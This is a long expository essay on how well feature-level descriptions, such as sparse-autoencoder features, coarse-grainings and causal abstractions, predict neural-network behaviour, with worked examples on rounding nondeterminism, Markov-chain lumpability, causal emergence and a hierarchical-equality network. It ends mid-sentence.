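# How well feature-level descriptions predict what neural networks do

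## What a network's low-level state is and why it is hard to use

A neural network is a long calculation. Engineers choose its form, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts its constants, known as weights, until the outputs fit a very large set of examples. Because nobody writes the resulting program by hand, people have to study it afterwards to learn how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that does this by examining the numbers inside the network.

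A network's low-level state consists of all its weights and every activation, or intermediate number, that it computes during a run. This state is far too large to read, so researchers write shorter descriptions in terms of features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the activations encode. These feature-level descriptions leave out most of the low-level state. Whether they can still predict what the network does is an empirical question. People often confuse it with the questions of whether a description identifies the mechanism that produces the behaviour and whether it gives anyone a way to change that behaviour.

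### From a text to the next token

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a chain of additions. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding. This list starts off the residual stream, a running list that each layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

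$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix of weights. This gives a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how random the choice is. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, so "temperature zero" in practice means always choosing that token. A forward pass is one run of the model from embeddings to logits. To write a reply, the software repeatedly runs a forward pass and adds the chosen token to the text.

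Llama 3 8B, a small open model with about eight billion weights, computes roughly 2.4 million numbers for each token, based on the sizes given in Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, attention computes 6,144 numbers that determine which earlier tokens matter and what to copy from them, then 8,192 for its results before and after it recombines them. The MLP computes two lists of 14,336 numbers, multiplies them entry by entry to get a third, and reduces that to 4,096 numbers. Updating the residual stream twice adds 8,192. The total is 69,632 numbers per layer, or about 2.2 million for all 32 layers, and the 128,000 logits make up the rest. Reading them all at one per second, without stopping, would take 27 days. The count leaves out the attention weights, which number 1,024 for every token of text so far.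 The same count for the largest model in the family, with 405 billion weights, is about 33 million.

### What "intractable" can mean

People often call this state intractable, and the word covers several different problems.

One difficulty is that nobody can take in 2.4 million numbers, so recording them does not explain what the network did. The recording itself is easy. An engineer who has the weights can save every number in a forward pass, change one of them, run the pass again and compare. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that biological systems do not allow this degree of access and control. Neuroscientists cannot yet measure all the signals arriving at a single cortical neuron in a living animal. Physicists also lack such access to a gas, because a litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules and no instrument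 records where each one is and how fast it moves.

Another problem is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ prompts of just ten tokens, more than there are atoms in the Earth, so any test covers only a tiny fraction of them. Barez and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. This problem is independent of the first. A network that adds two one-digit numbers has only 100 possible inputs, so someone could test it completely and still not understand its weights.

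The low-level state is also hard to predict in advance. The weights and the prompt determine it, but nobody knows a general way to compute all of it with less work than running the network. This matters more for long replies, because the activations at the 500th token depend on the 499 tokens before it. By leaving out most of the state, a feature-level description might predict a few facts with less computation. This is most likely to work where the description has closure, meaning that its current state predicts its next state as well as the full details would.

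### Rounding differences that change the text

The omitted details sometimes change a network's output, even when they are small. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

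The differences start with arithmetic. A forward pass contains many long sums, and the order of additions can affect the results because computers keep only a limited number of digits. In a format with three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

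Researchers disagree about why the order varies. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, point to parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU), whose scheduling can change the order of a sum. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for the normal forward pass, noting that the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave exactly the same result each time. It argues that the order varies with batch size. A server handles several users' requests together, and its routines split up the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the last digits of one user's result depend on how busy the server is. When the engineers substituted routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that fixing the order slows one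 widely used serving program by about 34% on average.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With the common 16-bit format BF16, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to the MATH500 problem set diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% with the 32-bit format FP32. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. The model therefore chose a different word, which affected the words that followed.

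Rounding changes probabilities most in near-ties like this because of how the softmax function converts logits into probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens, and rounding shifts the gap between their logits by 0.1. A probability of 0.5 moves to about 0.525, but one of 0.99 moves only to 0.991. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern in real models. They ran prompts 50 times in batches with other requests and tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of those probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations occurred at probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

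Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, shifted the embeddings of prompts by amounts close to the limit of the number format and measured the effect on the final activations. Most shifts vanished entirely, but a few grew through the layers, almost regardless of their direction. They call this chaotic, although the drift they report in the final state stayed below 0.02, which would rarely change the top token when it has a clear lead. At a near-tie that they constructed, neighbouring shifts a ten-billionth apart produced different top tokens about 16% of the time.

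### Which facts about the output stay stable

The exact wording of a reply is the hardest part to predict. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature zero. They counted how often all ten replies matched character for character, and how often all ten contained the same answer. For GPT-4o on logic puzzles about the order of three objects, the wording matched on 36.8% of questions and the answer on 99.6%. On a task about humorous edits of band and film names, the figures were 0% and 95.2%. On college mathematics, the wording never matched, and the answer matched on only half of the questions. Longer replies tended to be less stable, as one would expect if each extra token adds another chance of a near-tie between candidate tokens.

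Results from data processing look better. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that output strings differed in about 1% to 7% of cases, but more than 99% of outputs counted as equivalent. A language model judged equivalence, so the second figure is a little less reliable than the first.

Averages over many questions are even steadier. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, one reasoning model's MATH500 answers diverged more than 90% of the time, but its accuracy on that set had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point across the 12 set-ups. On the AIME'24 competition problems, the standard deviation was about nine points. That set has just 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 points.

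Correctness can also look more stable than it is. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies Soft Thinking, which feeds a blend of likely tokens back into the model instead of a single chosen token. Changing the batch size altered the answers to 21% of 256 school mathematics problems, but only 6.2% switched between right and wrong. However, the model solved only 22% to 30% of the problems in that set-up, so many of the changes could have been from one wrong answer to another. When both runs received the same recorded blends, the share of changed answers fell to 6%, so most of the divergence came through the feedback loop.

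### Features, circuits, ablation and sparse autoencoders

An obvious way to shorten the description would be to label each neuron, meaning each single entry in an MLP's middle list. Some neurons have a clear subject. Others respond to several unrelated things, and this has pushed researchers towards patterns across many entries. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour tied to it. The usual candidate is a direction. On this view an activation is roughly a weighted sum,

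$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on the current input. The directions may outnumber the entries of $h$, an idea that goes by the name of superposition. None of this is settled. Sharkey and colleagues say that satisfying formal definitions of a feature remain elusive, and some known representations do not fit the pattern of one direction per concept. Finding a direction that works also does not show that it is the only one. A direction that switches refusals on and off, for instance, may be one of several ways in which a model encodes refusal.

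A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and the connections between them that is thought to produce a given behaviour. The parts can be attention heads (the parallel units within attention), MLPs or features.

The basic test of whether a component matters is ablation, which means removing its contribution and seeing what changes. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the experimenter can take out one term of the sum and let the rest of the forward pass continue. The choice of replacement value can affect the result. Suppose a component outputs about 5 on most inputs and 5.2 on questions. Setting its output to zero removes the constant 5 as well as the extra 0.2. Training has fitted the later layers to that constant, so the network may break for reasons unrelated to questions. Setting the output to its average removes only the extra 0.2. The experimenter can also substitute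 the component's output on another input, chosen at random or, in an interchange intervention, chosen to test a specific hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding candidate features without naming them beforehand. It is a small second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

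ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $f$ holds the strengths of the features, the columns of $W_d$ are their directions, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

so it penalises both a poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

In a toy example, three features share two dimensions, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder measures how far $h$ points along each direction, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, then $h = (2, 0)$. The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. If the second feature is also present, at strength 1, then $h = (1.5, 0.87)$. The encoder computes 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and ReLU turns these into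 1.5, 0 and 0. The second feature is missed, the first is too weak, and the reconstruction $(1.5, 0)$ has a squared error equal to a quarter of the squared length of $h$. Packing more features than dimensions into a space works well as long as few of them are active together, which is why the method encourages sparsity.

### What to predict, and how to score it

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Predictive adequacy is a narrower concept. It is how accurately a description predicts a stated kind of behaviour on a stated range of inputs, compared with a simple baseline.

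| Prediction target | Possible score | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A feature's activity on each token | Correlation, or AUC-ROC for on and off | The description of a different feature |
| The next token | Average of $-\log p$ for the token that comes next | How common each token is overall |
| An average tendency, such as the share of requests refused | Error in the predicted rate | The rate in an earlier test |
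| The effect of an intervention, such as an ablation | Error in the predicted change of output | "No change", or the effect of a random intervention of equal size |
| Behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those behind the description | Accuracy on the new inputs | A predictor that uses only the text and past outputs |

Success on one row does not guarantee success on another. For example, a description could predict the rate of refusals very well without helping to predict which request the model will refuse next.

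The baseline matters because simple rules can predict many of these targets accurately. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, the rule "never active" is right 99.9% of the time. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, the rule "it always refuses" is 95% accurate, so a description built from thousands of features that is 96% accurate improves on the baseline by one percentage point.

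Correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together linearly, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. It ignores scale, so predicted activations of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with actual activations of 10, 20 and 30, even though every prediction is far too low. Correlation may be good enough for checking whether a label fits a feature, but not for working out how the feature affects the output.

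AUC-ROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Suppose a predictor gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two tokens where a feature is active, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three where it is inactive. It ranks five of the six positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUC-ROC is 0.83. The measure does not depend on how rare the positives are. A yes-or-no predictor that flags 90% of active tokens and 5% of inactive ones has an AUC-ROC of 0.925. But if the feature is active on one token in a thousand, fewer than one in fifty of the predictor's flags are correct.

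Variation between runs can also limit how high a description can score. In Atil and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of the college mathematics questions, so even a perfect account of the model, applied to the prompt alone, could not have predicted every answer in a given run. Routines that add numbers in a fixed order remove this limit, and anyone scoring a description on exact outputs needs either to use them or to measure how often the network repeats its output on the same input.

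## When a coarse description can predict without the details

A coarse description sorts the detailed states of a system into fewer groups and records only which group the system is in. It is a function $f$ that maps the detailed state $X_t$ at time $t$ to a coarse state $Z_t = f(X_t)$. A thermometer reading is a coarse description of the air in a room, and a list of active features is a coarse description of a network's activations. $Z_t$ changes only when $X_t$ does, though $X_t$ can change a great deal without changing $Z_t$.

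Some coarse descriptions have closure, which means that someone who has followed the coarse state could not predict its future any better by seeing the details. That person needs only the coarse state and a rule for updating it.

### Merging two states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Take one with three states and these chances of moving in one step:

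| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose an observer only wants to know when the system is in c. States a and b both lead to c with probability 0.3, so the observer can merge them into one group, A. Starting from A, the chance of being in c two steps later is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.33. The full three-state calculation gives the same result whether the system starts in a or b. The two states differ only in how likely the system is to move to each state within the group.

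If the row for b is changed to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the chance of moving to c is 0.3 from a but 0.5 from b. The forecast from A then depends on the probability $w$ that the system is in a, which the coarse description omits. The forecast is $0.3w + 0.5(1-w)$, which is 0.32 for $w = 0.9$ and 0.48 for $w = 0.1$.

Earlier coarse states now give information about this mix. In this chain, c leads to b but never directly to a, so a system that has just left c must be in b, and the forecast is 0.5. If the system stays in A, the forecast drops to 0.42 after one step and 0.38 after two, and eventually settles near 0.34. The merged chain's next step therefore depends on its earlier states as well as its current one, even though the detailed chain's next step depends only on its current state.

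Lumpability is the condition that rules this out. A chain is exactly lumpable for a given grouping if, for any two states $x$ and $x'$ in the same group and every group $G$,

$$\sum_{y\in G} p(y\mid x) = \sum_{y\in G} p(y\mid x').$$

In the three-state chain, the condition is $p(c\mid a) = p(c\mid b)$. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) calls the condition strong lumpability when it holds for any starting probabilities, and notes that most groupings fail it.

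Groupings that can predict without the details often rely on a symmetry. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, $n$ molecules sit in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with probability $q$. If $z$ molecules are on the left, $z$ falls by one with probability $qz/n$ and rises by one with probability $q(n-z)/n$, no matter which molecules they are. Forty molecules have over a trillion arrangements but only 41 possible counts, and the current count is enough to calculate the exact probability of each future count.

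Approximate lumpability allows the sums to differ a little. If the coarse rule misstates the chance of any coarse outcome by at most $\varepsilon$ in one step, its forecast $k$ steps ahead is off by at most $k\varepsilon$, because each step adds at most $\varepsilon$ and the coarse chain never magnifies earlier errors. If the chances of moving to c are 0.30 and 0.31 and the rule uses 0.305, the error after ten steps is at most 0.05. With chances of 0.3 and 0.5 and a rule of 0.4, the bound after ten steps is 1, which is no guarantee, although the actual error may be much smaller.

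### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas and colleagues extend these ideas to systems with longer memories. They start with software, where the result of the command `c = a + b` depends on the values of `a` and `b`, not on the condition of each transistor. They ask when a natural system has a coarse level that is self-contained in this way, and define three forms of closure.

Informational closure is about prediction. Mutual information, written $I$, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A coarse description is informationally closed if

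$$I(\text{past of } X;\ \text{future of } Z \mid \text{past of } Z) = 0.$$

In words, someone who already has the coarse history learns nothing more about the coarse future from the detailed history.

Causal closure depends on two ways of grouping histories. The first groups coarse histories that give the same forecast for $Z$, and the second groups detailed histories by the same test. The description is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, so that every detailed difference that matters to the coarse future also shows up in the coarse history. Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to informational closure, and add that it supports conclusions about interventions only if the detailed description covers the whole system. A neural network is a favourable case because engineers have full access to it.

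Each level can be described as a machine that changes its internal state as data come in. The coarse process is computationally closed if the simplest machine that predicts it is a coarse version of the simplest machine that predicts the detailed process. When the coarse state depends only on the current detailed state, informational closure implies computational closure.

The reverse does not hold, as a chain with four states shows. The system moves from states 1 and 3 to 1 or 2, and from states 2 and 4 to 3 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The coarse description merges 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs has the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin, so a machine with a single state describes it completely. But an observer who could see the detailed state would predict the next letter every time.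 Nobody could discover this from the coarse record alone, so a test for closure needs access to the details.

Closure is also easy to achieve in useless ways. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that putting every state into a single group passes a consistency test. The resulting description predicts its own future perfectly because the system is always in that group. A useful coarse description has to include the behaviour that someone wants to forecast.

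### Treating layers as time steps

The Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, has an exactly closed description in terms of features. It consists of $n$ units with values $x_i$ of 1 or −1, and its weights store $m$ patterns $p^1,\dots,p^m$ through the rule $w_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_\mu p_i^\mu p_j^\mu$. The input to unit $j$ is then

$$\sum_i w_{ij}x_i = \sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu, \qquad Z^\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^\mu x_i.$$

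$Z^\mu$ measures the overlap between the current state and pattern $\mu$, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite. Each unit's input and the probabilities for the next step depend on the current state only through these overlaps. In a network with 1,000 units and five patterns, the five overlaps therefore predict their own next values as well as all 1,000 units would. Each overlap measures activity along a direction in activation space, much like a feature. The overlaps are guaranteed to predict this well because the designer built the weights out of the patterns, but training a language model does not guarantee the same for its features.

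In a transformer, layers can be treated as time steps. Let $H_\ell$ be the residual streams at all token positions after layer $\ell$. The next layer computes $H_{\ell+1}$ from $H_\ell$ and its own weights. A coarse description $z_\ell = f_\ell(H_\ell)$ is closed from one layer to the next if some rule gives $z_{\ell+1} = g_\ell(z_\ell)$. Equivalently, two prompts with the same coarse state after one layer must have the same coarse state after the next. The description and the rule may both differ between layers because the weights do. Rosas and colleagues assume a process whose statistics stay the same over time, so their theorems do not automatically apply here, but the basic definition of closure does.

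*Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a looser version of this picture. It assumes that once layer $\ell+1$ is known, layer $\ell$ adds very little information about layer $\ell+2$, and it includes a slack term for whatever layer $\ell$ does add. The slack is zero for the complete residual streams, because each layer's only input is the stream from the layer before it. The term matters when the state is incomplete, for example when it covers only one token position or a list of features.

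Some evidence suggests that layers remove detail, which would help the current values of a coarse description roughly determine its later ones. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that when researchers disturbed the residual stream, it tended to return close to its original path, most reliably in the lower layers. They observed this in a space with fewer dimensions than the full stream, so some differences may have survived outside it. Islam and colleagues similarly found that most tiny shifts to a prompt's embeddings vanish, although a few grow.

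*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) proposes a mechanism based on attention, which it compares to diffusion, where linked points gradually average their values. A pattern of differences with decay rate $\lambda$ keeps a fraction $e^{-t\lambda}$ of its size after time $t$. At $t = 3$, a pattern with $\lambda = 1.5$ has shrunk to about 1% of its size, while one with $\lambda = 0.05$ is still at 86%. Differences between tokens that attend strongly to each other fade quickly, so these tokens merge into a block before the differences between blocks disappear. The equation includes only averaging, but a real layer also has an MLP, which can increase differences again.

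### Conditional irrelevance

Often people want to predict one particular outcome, and the coarse description does not need to forecast its whole future. The philosopher James Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, introduces a concept that fits this case, conditional irrelevance. A detail is conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if it can affect the outcome, but makes no further difference once the coarse variable has a fixed value. For an outcome $Y$, this requires

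$$P(Y\mid do(X=x)) = P(Y\mid do(X=x')) \quad\text{whenever } f(x)=f(x'),$$

where $do$ means that an experimenter sets the state instead of just observing it. Causal abstraction applies a related test to networks by comparing them with a simpler causal model under matched interventions.

One of Woodward's examples is a pigeon that pecks at red targets. The target's shade matters, because changing it from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but changing it from scarlet to crimson makes no difference because both are red. Woodward thinks that talk of higher and lower "levels" is just a way of making local claims like this. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on that account, adds that the irrelevance can be partial, so that some details still matter after the coarse facts are fixed.

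Whether a coarse description is enough also depends on the outcome being predicted. In the first version of the Markov chain, the difference between a and b doesn't affect the probability of moving to c, but it does affect the probability that the next state is a, which is 0.6 from a and 0.2 from b. *Causal Emergence* (Eberhardt and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a penalty kick. A rough description of the kick may be enough for a goalkeeper to predict whether the ball will go left or right, but predicting exactly where it will enter the goal may take every detail. Similarly, a coarse description might predict a language model's answer but not its wording.

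Woodward also distinguishes between knowing that an explanation could be derived in principle and actually having it. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand superconductivity, though he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Someone with a complete copy of a network's weights is in a similar position, because they cannot see just by looking at the weights which differences matter to a given behaviour.

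### Ignoring a bit and summarising it

If ten random bits are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, someone who sees only nine of them can only guess whether the total number of 1s is odd. The tenth bit is equally likely to be 0, which leaves the answer unchanged, or 1, which flips it. Ignoring a tenth of the detail therefore reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, the same as seeing none of the bits.

One bit is enough to summarize the earlier bits when computing the parity of a string. The summary starts at $s_0 = 0$ and flips whenever the next bit is 1. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, this running parity is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Nine bits have 512 possible histories, but only their running parity affects the final answer. Each earlier bit is relevant by itself, but none adds any information once the running parity is known. Computing the summary still requires reading every bit, so the saving is in how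 much has to be stored.

Rosas and colleagues describe a ring of cells, each holding 0 or 1, in which parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) is closed at every step. At each step, every cell takes the parity of itself and its two neighbours. Each old bit therefore counts three times in the new total, and since three is odd, the parity of the whole ring never changes. For example, on a ring of five cells, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 becomes 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, and both have an odd number of 1s. The ring's current parity is enough to predict its parity at every later step, but not the value of any single cell.

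A feature-level description that drops detail, for example by discarding all weakly active features, is therefore different from one that summarises it, for example by combining many activations into a single value. How much of the state a description leaves out is a poor guide to how well the description predicts. Ranking parts by their individual importance can also mislead. In the parity example, no set of nine or fewer bits gives any information about the answer, so a method that kept only individually predictive bits would keep none.

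How much accuracy a description loses by ignoring a part also depends on the inputs. If the missing bit is 1 in 90% of cases, an observer can assume it is 1 and get the parity right 90% of the time. A description that drops this bit would predict well on such inputs but fail if the bit became random.

### Whether a coarse level can be causally stronger

So far a coarse description has at best matched the detailed one at predicting a given outcome. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further, claiming that a coarse level can have stronger causal relationships than the fine level beneath it. Hoel and two co-authors introduced this theory, called causal emergence, in 2013 and used effective information to measure causal strength. To compute effective information, an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often and finds the mutual information between the chosen state and the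 next one.

Eberhardt and Lee discuss one of Hoel's examples, a system with eight states. State 8 always leads back to itself, and each of states 1 to 7 leads to a random one of those seven. The effective information is a little over half a bit, because the current state determines whether the next state will be one of the seven but not which one. Merging states 1 to 7 leaves two coarse states that each always lead back to themselves, which raises the effective information to one bit.

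The main objection is that this gain comes from the distribution of interventions that the experimenter imposes. The system starts in one of the seven in seven cases out of eight in the fine-grained test, but only half the time in the coarse test. With the fine-grained proportions, both descriptions would have 0.54 bits of effective information. With the coarse proportions, both would have one bit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the theory in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) concede that average effective information does not rise at the coarse level under the observed distribution. They still found causal emergence with other measures of causation and in individual transitions.

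Hoel had addressed this worry in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) by arguing that the inputs a system receives in nature may have the required distribution. Eberhardt and Lee reply that this must be tested empirically for each system, so the theory identifies potential causal emergence, not necessarily actual causal emergence.

Eberhardt and Lee also show that maximising effective information can merge states with different effects. In one chain with three states, the first two lead to the third with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Merging them raises the effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788, but gives an average probability of 0.15, which is wrong for both. As in the earlier Markov chain, the merged state hides a mix of states with different effects. They compare it to total cholesterol, which combines two types that may have opposite effects on heart disease, so the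 effect of raising the total depends on which type goes up.

The grouping with the highest effective information can even change with the length of a time step. In another of their examples, two states each lead to a third with probability 0.5, so the chain is exactly lumpable. Merging the two states raises effective information when it is measured over one step but lowers it over two, even though the merged chain predicts correctly in both cases.

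*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory to address several of these problems. It replaces effective information with two basic quantities. Sufficiency is the probability of an effect given its cause, and necessity is one minus the probability of the effect without that cause. Hoel merges states step by step and attributes any gain in these quantities to the scale where it appears, so a coarse level's contribution adds to the fine level's instead of replacing it. To reject inconsistent groupings, Hoel starts a random walker in every state, compares the fine and coarse forecasts over five steps, and discards the grouping if they differ at all. This test rules out merging the states with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1.

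Hoel argues that the gains no longer depend on a uniform distribution of interventions. The eight-state example supports this, but the remaining gain there comes from how the score is scaled. One version of the new score divides the mutual information by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of states. With the fine-grained proportions at both levels, the mutual information is 0.54 bits for both descriptions, so the score is $0.54/\log_2 8 = 0.18$ for the detailed description and $0.54/\log_2 2 = 0.54$ for the coarse one. The coarse description is more economical, but it predicts the next group no better than the detailed state does.

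Hoel accepts that prediction and causation are different, but objects that closure or lumpability by themselves show only that a coarse description is a valid compression. A valid compression is enough for predicting behaviour, but finding one is much harder than checking it. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways and twenty states in more than 50 trillion, so nobody can try every grouping for a language model. Rosas and colleagues also say that their theory is not straightforward to apply to data from large systems. A failed search would not show that a system is computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to running it step by step, because an untried grouping might work.

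## Matching a simple algorithm to a network's internal variables

Researchers can find a coarse description without trying every grouping by starting from the task. They write a short algorithm that solves it, guess which parts of the network hold the algorithm's intermediate results, and test the guess by changing those parts.

Different algorithms can give the same outputs, so comparing outputs is not enough to tell which one a network follows. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give the example of "(p and q) or r" and "(p or r) and (q or r)", which agree for every combination of true and false. Only the first computes "p and q" as an intermediate step. To find out which one a network follows, researchers have to intervene on its internal state.

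### Two routes to the same result

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. Short algorithms and neural networks both fit this definition. An intervention replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant. The variables that depend on that variable are then recomputed, and all others keep their values.

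Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ does the same for interventions. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ in a stated set,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention, applies it to the algorithm and runs the algorithm, which must give the same result.

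Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show why the set of interventions has to be stated. In their example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of the same group respond alike to each of two advertisements. A coarse model records each group's vote total and who wins. Running an advertisement has an obvious counterpart in the coarse model, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes has none, because no coarse variable stands for a single voter.

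Beckers and Halpern call the most practical version constructive abstraction. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to its own group of low-level variables, the groups do not overlap, and any low-level variables outside the groups have no counterpart in the algorithm.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the task is to decide whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal. The answer is yes for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but no for A, A, B, C. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first two objects are equal ($B_1$), whether the last two are equal ($B_2$), and then whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree ($C$).

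Their hand-built network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

The first two units add up to the gap $a = |x_1-x_2|$ and the last two to the gap $b = |x_3-x_4|$. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, $a$ and $b$. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

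$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b| - 0.99(a+b)\big).$$

An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no. The minus signs are essential because with plus signs the output would be 0 only when both gaps were 0, so the network would give the wrong answer for every input with two unequal pairs. An earlier version of the example, in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), has the same signs but uses $1-\epsilon$ in place of 0.99.

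| Input | Gaps $a$, $b$ | Value before the last ReLU | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 3, 3, 5, 2 | 0, 3 | 3 − 2.97 = 0.03 | no | no |
| 3, 1, 5, 2 | 2, 3 | 1 − 4.95 = −3.95 | yes | yes |

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the internal workings of the algorithm and the network by aligning $B_1$ with the first two hidden units and $B_2$ with the other two. Each variable counts as "same" when its two units are equal, which happens only when both are 0. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

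An interchange intervention tests this alignment by running the network on a base input while replacing some of its hidden values with those from a source input. If the base is 3, 3, 5, 5 and the source is 3, 1, 5, 2, the first two hidden units are 0 and 0 on the base, and 2 and 0 on the source. Copying the source values into the base run makes $a = 2$ and leaves $b = 0$, so the value before the last ReLU is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network's answer is no. The same intervention on the algorithm changes $B_1$ to "different" and leaves $B_2$ as "same", so its answer is also no. Both inputs give yes without the intervention, so the network could not have reached this answer by repeating either original result.

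The algorithm in the paper takes only inputs of 0 and 1, so every gap is 0 or 1 and the match is exact. The formula also shows what happens with other numbers. If $a$ is the larger gap and $b$ is not zero, the value before the last ReLU is

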